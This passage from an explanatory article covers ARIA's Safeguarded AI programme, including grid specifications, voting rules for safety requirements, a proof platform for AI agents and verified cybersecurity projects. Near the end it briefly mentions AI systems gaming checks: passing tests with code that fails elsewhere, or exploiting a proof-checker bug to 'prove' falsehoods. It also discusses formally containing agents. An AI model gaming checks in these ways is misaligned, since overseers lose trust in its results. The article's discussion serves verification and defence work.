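or about 1 in 2,800. Now let electricity become cheaper at midnight, and let all 200 controllers learn to wait for it. At midnight the load jumps to 1,400 kW.

Every controller in the example behaves sensibly for its own household, so testing them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The specification has to limit the total load, even though no controller can observe it. It also has to require that the cars are charged by morning, since otherwise a controller that never charges anything would pass. The world model has to include the controllers' reactions to the same price. If it treats the homes as independent, a correct proof could certify a system that overloads the transformer every night.

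Morstyn's team set out to produce safety specifications, a series of test problems, and software for designing, comparing and scaling up controllers. The test problems may be useful even if the proofs turn out to be too hard at full scale, because researchers could still use them to compare rival methods on the same task. HASH's experience suggests that the caution of large organisations could slow adoption even with guarantees.

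Driving is harder to model, because nobody can list everything that might appear on a road. Burton's team at York received £460,000 to study it in simulation. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes how the team would compare narrow components, such as one that classifies objects, with AI that has a much broader role in the car. The team would also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and make it compatible with existing car standards and regulation. A safety case is weaker than a proof that the car is safe, but regulators and manufacturers already know how to read one, and a proof about one component could serve as evidence within it.

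### Who decides what is safe enough

All these projects need somebody to choose the specification. The six teams ARIA selected for TA1.4 worked on that choice and the institutions around it.

Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads the project on combining people's safety preferences. He works in social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many opinions into one decision.

Suppose five people must agree on the highest acceptable chance of a blackout on any one day. Their answers are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 3,700. If the first person exaggerates and says 1 in 100, the average rises to about 1 in 480, so averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 10,000 in both cases. As long as people prefer limits closer to their own, nobody can get a better result under the median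 rule by lying.

The median works for a single number but does not help much in choosing between different kinds of requirement, where a majority can easily leave others with none of the requirements they want. For example, ten people might be choosing among five possible requirements for a grid controller that can meet only three. Six people approve of A (no grid-wide collapse), B (hospitals keep their power) and C (low bills). The other four live in an outlying district and approve of D (no district loses power two evenings running) and E (a warning before every cut). Choosing the three most popular requirements gives A, B and C, so the controller may cut off the same district every evening.

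Proportional approval voting avoids this. Each person contributes 1 point for the first chosen requirement that they approve of, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third. The totals are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\{A,B,C\}&: \quad 6\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right) = 11\\
\{A,B,D\}&: \quad 6\left(1+\tfrac12\right) + 4 = 13\\
\{A,D,E\}&: \quad 6 + 4\left(1+\tfrac12\right) = 12.
\end{aligned}
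$$

The second set beats the other two, and the district gets one of its requirements. Brill helped define a test for this kind of fairness, called justified representation. With ten people and three places, if a group of at least 10/3 people all approve of the same requirement, at least one of them should approve of one of the winners. The district's four residents are a large enough group for the test to cover.

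However, the set of B, C and D also scores 13, so a tie-break could remove the requirement against a grid-wide collapse. The rule treats a catastrophe and a high bill as the same kind of item. A sensible procedure would fix some requirements in advance and put only the rest to a vote.

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on law-following AI, meaning AI systems designed to obey the law even when the user asks for something illegal. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on specifications produced through public deliberation, in which people hear evidence and discuss it before they decide, and on the infrastructure for it. Deliberation could change people's answers before a voting rule combines them. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed to build a research field around better formal models of society, which is a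 longer-term project than developing a voting rule or a legal standard.

The other two teams looked at AI developers. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studied how organisations that develop advanced AI might use AI in their own governance. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham and Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany worked on verifying safety while preserving privacy.

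Dalrymple hopes that rival developers will check each other's certificates. But checking a supermartingale certificate normally requires knowing how the controller acts in each state, and few companies would show a rival that. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are a possible solution because they convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a hidden controller meets a public specification. The world model would also have to be public, or the rival would not know what had been proved. These proofs require a lot of computation for large neural networks.

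### A contest for one £18m grant

The old TA2 was supposed to supply the AI that would make all this practical, including the AI that would check whether a plan is safe. For that check, ARIA was willing to accept amortised inference, a weaker alternative to a proof certificate in which a neural network learns to estimate probabilities quickly instead of calculating each one from scratch. ARIA allowed methods whose estimates are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, as computing power grows. On any finite computer, the network might estimate a risk at one in 10,000 when the true figure is one in 100. A certificate avoids this problem, at least relative to its world model, but may be impossible to find for a complicated system. ARIA let applicants argue for whichever approach they thought would work.

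The contest had two stages. In the first, ARIA offered a total of £1m to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to write full proposals over three and a half months. Teams without this money could still enter the second stage, where one winner would receive £18m for work in 2026 and 2027.

ARIA ruled out for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. An AI company could still take part by creating a separate British non-profit with its own board. In the second-stage call, ARIA also required at least £3.6m in conditional funding from elsewhere. Proposals could include up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on the organisational ones. Applicants had to explain how the board would be chosen and replaced, how the organisation would keep its non-profit character,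 and how it would prevent its inventions from passing to a successor with other aims.

The emphasis comes from Dalrymple's worry about misuse, since an AI system that plans well within a detailed model of a power grid could help someone attack the grid. But ARIA also wanted the organisation to share safety-critical information with other countries while preventing leaks of its models and algorithms, and left applicants to work out how to do both.

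The timetable was tight as well. The winner would start at the beginning of 2026, but the theory teams' language was not due until that September. The software platform was due in August or September 2027, and the application teams were to deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027. That left about four months with all the parts finished, and any delay in the theory could have shortened that time.

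ARIA says that it funded "a handful of teams" in the first stage, but it did not name them or describe their ideas in its calls. It had warned that it might fund no teams in the second stage. It had also asked applicants to predict how much of their improvement would come from general progress in AI. ARIA cited this progress as its reason for cancelling the £18m award and, later, the second phase of the old TA3.

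## The change of direction, the software platform and the cybersecurity teams, 2025 to 2026

ARIA ended the contest for the £18m machine learning award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple says in ARIA's interview about the decision that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed, without a special team to develop them. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose no winner, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the contest at once, an option that Dalrymple says hadn't occurred to him.

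ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the old TA3, the applications area, and gave a further reason. It had wanted TA3 to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, through narrow products with guarantees instead of a general-purpose chatbot. This could reduce the danger only if developers kept their riskiest models out of general circulation, and ARIA says that progress in AI has falsified the hypothesis that they might. A certificate for a grid controller limits the harm the controller does, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has an equally capable model without a gatekeeper.

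In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a different explanation, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. The two explanations are compatible. In Dalrymple's model of rival developers, each side benefits from holding back only if the other does too, and a gatekeeper that anyone can avoid by using another model gives neither side much reason to hold back. Ammann therefore wants to make society better at withstanding powerful AI, whoever controls it.

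The first is a good reason not to pay a new organisation to train specialised models. As evidence of recent progress, Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own. The test's designers estimated that this would take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. But neither reason counts against the application teams' work. The revised thesis still lists supply chains, electricity grids and clinical trials as places where guarantees could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Dalrymple argued for turning to software because he expected AI to change society sooner than he once had, and software projects show more quickly whether an idea works.

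All nine application projects were to run to their scheduled end. ARIA said it was considering extensions for "a small number" of teams that had made exceptional progress, and that it would contact them directly. In early December 2026, its programme page still described the extensions as under consideration. Existing contracts in TA1, the tooling area, did not change.

Under Ammann's thesis, the £18m goes to tooling. If ARIA had spent the full sum offered in every call, moved all £18m and added the £22m it has since put into cybersecurity, the total would be £67.5m, well over the programme's £59m. ARIA must therefore have spent less than it offered in at least one call, moved less than planned, or found more money.

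Dalrymple became the programme's Technical Advisor, and Ammann took over as Programme Director. She had helped to run the programme as Technical Specialist since before it began. In her thesis, she gave the teams the new aim of building a toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can produce verified work, and she chose cybersecurity as the toolkit's first test.

### A platform for agents that write proofs

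The original platform was for people modelling physical systems such as grids. The new one should also handle software, computer chips, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. Its main users will be AI agents, which can try thousands of approaches to a proof in parallel and may produce proofs far larger than any that people have written. Existing proof software is designed for human users and mostly stores its material in text files.

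Ammann's thesis proposes to store each model, specification and proof as a structure instead. Take the street in the earlier grid example, where homes with car chargers share a transformer that can carry 500 kW. Let p be the power of one charger in kilowatts and n the number that the controller may run at once. The platform would store the rule

$$p \times n \le 500$$

as a comparison between a product and a limit, with links to p and n wherever else they occur. An agent that changes p can then find every statement that depends on it, and the platform has to recheck only those.

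The same structure helps when several people or agents edit a model at once. Suppose that p is 7 and n is 60. One engineer raises n to 70, which gives a load of 490 kW. Meanwhile, another engineer switches the model to 8 kW chargers, which gives 480 kW with the original 60. Each change is safe, and because they affect different lines, a tool that compares text would combine them without complaint. The combined model allows

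$$8 \times 70 = 560 > 500.$$

Ammann wants the platform to report which rule the combination breaks, and to keep both abandoned and successful attempts so that an auditor can trace how a model reached its current form.

The planned platform would also make proof checking part of saving. A new statement could enter the database only with a proof that the checker accepts, much as ordinary databases already refuse an order from a customer who doesn't exist. Everything stored as a theorem would then be true, provided that the checker is sound and its basic assumptions hold. Supermartingales and other certificates would be stored with the models they apply to. When a certificate failed, the platform would keep the counterexample for the next search.

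Ammann also wants each agent to work on its own copy and share changes later, so that nobody has to wait for a central computer. This complicates checked saving. Both engineers in the example could have attached a valid proof to their change, since each change was safe in the copy where it was made. The platform therefore has to check the rule again when the copies are merged, and until then an agent's latest result might not be kept.

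Ink & Switch, a research lab whose director is Peter van Hardenberg, works on this problem for the programme. The lab helped to start the "local-first" movement in software, which keeps people's data on their own devices while still letting them collaborate. It also maintains Automerge, an open-source engine that merges copies of a document after people have edited them separately. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* sets out three projects over 30 months:

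- **GAIOS** is a shared working environment, or "collaborative operating system", for people and language models working together on safety-critical tasks.
- **Geolog** is the data store. It builds on Automerge and on the work of the theory teams, and combines a history that people can audit with encryption and a system of permissions.
- **Clearcut** adapts the lab's tools for the programme's mathematicians, to speed up their research.

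The lab says it joined because Dalrymple had seen that working with untrusted partners requires version control and a history to review. An AI agent is such a partner. A person can accept its proof once the checker has passed it, but still has to see whether the agent changed the specification.

Ink & Switch promises open-source versions of all three. It writes of the programme's ambitions that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome", but thinks the parts will still be useful. The lab sought extra working capital through the funding platform Manifund, which agreed to an interest-free loan over 24 months rather than a grant.

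HASH, the supply-chain start-up, is responsible for part of the interface. ARIA's programme overview does not give the number of teams it chose for the platform and interfaces.

The interface matters more as AI takes over the proofs, because people then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants tools that help experts put unwritten knowledge into words and show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. HASH's interviews suggest this will be slow work.

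### Why cybersecurity

In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control had moved connections from dedicated wires to the internet, and a verified component at each end could protect them without redesigning the whole system. The idea had a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. HACMS used formal methods to harden the control systems of real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and those systems withstood intense attacks by professional testers. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

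In its cybersecurity call of May 2026, ARIA argues that AI has made the need urgent. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use such models too, but they have to fix every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one.

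ARIA thinks this advantage comes from the way people build software. An attack over a network works by sending data that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can state everything the program may do, and prove that it never does anything else, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's essay on the subject, asks whether AI and formal methods could support an effort as large as the one to repair the world's computers before the year 2000.

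The argument applies only to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", which excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, and leaks through physical signals such as a chip's power use. Even within those limits, a proof about a program's source code does not cover errors that the compiler adds when it translates the code for a processor, or flaws in the processor itself. ARIA wants teams to extend proofs down through these layers. They will often have to write the exact definitions a proof depends on first, because manufacturers usually describe their processors' instructions in hundreds of pages of prose.

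### What a Blue Team has to prove

The call divides the work between Blue Teams, which build and verify security-critical components, and one independent Red Team, which attacks them. Each Blue Team gets about £2.5m to £3.5m, and the Red Team gets £2m to £3m. Every Blue Team must state a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do, and list the assumptions behind its proof. AI must be central to each Blue Team's method.

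One of ARIA's example targets shows what this involves. WireGuard is a widely used system for encrypted connections between computers. An organisation that relies on it also needs a "control plane", software that decides which devices may connect to which others and sends out the necessary keys. The attacker in ARIA's example may tamper with this traffic, try to enrol a device without permission, or take over one legitimate machine. The central requirement, slightly simplified, is that in every state s that the system can get into,

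$$\forall d, r:\quad \mathrm{CanReach}_s(d,r) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Allowed}_s(d,r).$$

Here d is any device and r any resource, such as a server. A team can prove this by showing that the rule holds when the system starts and that no operation can break it, whether someone adds a device, replaces a key, changes the policy or revokes access. The rule then holds after any sequence of operations.

The difficulty is in defining CanReach. Suppose a company revokes a stolen laptop's access while one server has lost contact with the control plane. The control plane correctly works out new settings that exclude the laptop, but the server still has the old ones and lets the thief in. If CanReach refers to the settings the control plane has worked out, the theorem is true even though the company is exposed. If it refers to what the server actually does, the theorem is false until the team changes the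 design, perhaps by making old settings expire. ARIA's threat model includes access that persists after revocation, so a team could not ignore this problem. In other cases, the Red Team may be the first to notice such a gap.

Teams work in eight-week sprints, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the Red Team's attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout, and its report must include whatever is needed to reproduce a successful attack. Projects that began on the planned date of 1 September 2026 have 65 weeks before the programme ends, enough for seven sprints and some breaks. ARIA expects teams of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, which could total £1.4m over seven sprints, or about half of a typical award.

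The schedule requires much faster verification than the original work on seL4, a 9,300-line operating-system core. At the pace of that work, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in which language models had to write programs with proofs from 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic checking, 44% in a version of the Rust language, and 27% in the proof language Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what the teams can do. But a Blue Team also has to find the right specification, which the benchmark supplied.

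### The eight projects

By early December 2026, ARIA had announced eight projects with a total of £22m in funding, an average of £2.75m each. ARIA says in its programme overview that the projects cover software and hardware and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The overview does not name the projects or their leads.

Formal methods are better suited to containing an agent than to making the agent itself safe. A team can specify which files and network connections a program may use, and prove that the surrounding software enforces those limits whatever the agent tries, but nobody knows how to specify everything a good assistant should do. The proof would not show that the agent uses its permitted connections well.

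The call lists other areas that interested ARIA. One is the software that runs AI models for many customers at once, where a flaw could expose one customer's data to another or let someone steal the model. Another is the proof checker. An AI that searches hard enough for a proof may instead find a bug in the checker that lets it "prove" something false. This would put every other project's results in doubt, so a verified checker is unusually valuable.

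The number of projects may strain the arrangements for testing them. ARIA planned for a Red Team that would test three to five Blue Teams' systems in the same week of each sprint. Even if one of the eight projects is the Red Team, that leaves seven systems, each with its own threat model and style of proof. If the Red Team has to divide its week among all seven, finding no flaws in a system will be weaker evidence that it is secure. More projects may follow, since the Blue Team call is still open. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the latest round, though ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way.

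### What public money can add

Each ARIA programme is supposed to pursue something that is unlikely to happen without ARIA. The cybersecurity projects will find this requirement hard to meet, because the general AI models that led ARIA to drop the machine learning award are also getting better at proving software correct. Anthropic has started such work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind has started on the code of the messaging service Signal.

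ARIA can reply that secure software needs more than skill at finding proofs. Somebody also has to choose the components that matter most, agree on a specification with the people who run them, and get the result into use. The call therefore favours components that many other systems depend on, and ARIA offers to introduce teams to the operators of critical infrastructure. Teams own what they build but must publish every specification and proof so that outsiders can check them. If a team has done nothing to bring its component into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

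The history of seL4 supports this reply up to a point. Proofcraft (2026), a company that specialises in such proofs, announced in August that it had completed the proof of seL4's security for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design found in most smartphones. The proof shows that one application cannot learn another's secrets through seL4 without permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, so this kind of verification already had public funding. In April 2024 the company had announced a proof that the code does what its specification requires, and a year later a proof that applications cannot tamper with each other's data. It had other projects in the meantime, but these intervals are many times longer than ARIA's sprints. If the Blue Teams can produce comparable results in months, that will matter well beyond their own components.

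Dalrymple also hopes that the AI companies will use the programme's open-source tools to train their models. A model can learn to pass software tests with code that fails elsewhere, but a proof checker is much harder to cheat. Better models would then make the tools more useful, and the benefit could outlast the programme. The training might also help the models with tasks unrelated to defence.

ARIA's estimate of the potential benefit is less convincing. ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year, attributes 30% to 40% of that to pure cyber, and concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The estimate assumes a solution for practically all the software that matters, but the programme is paying for a handful of components. It also assumes that attackers who can no longer break the code will give up, when many of them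 could deceive staff instead.
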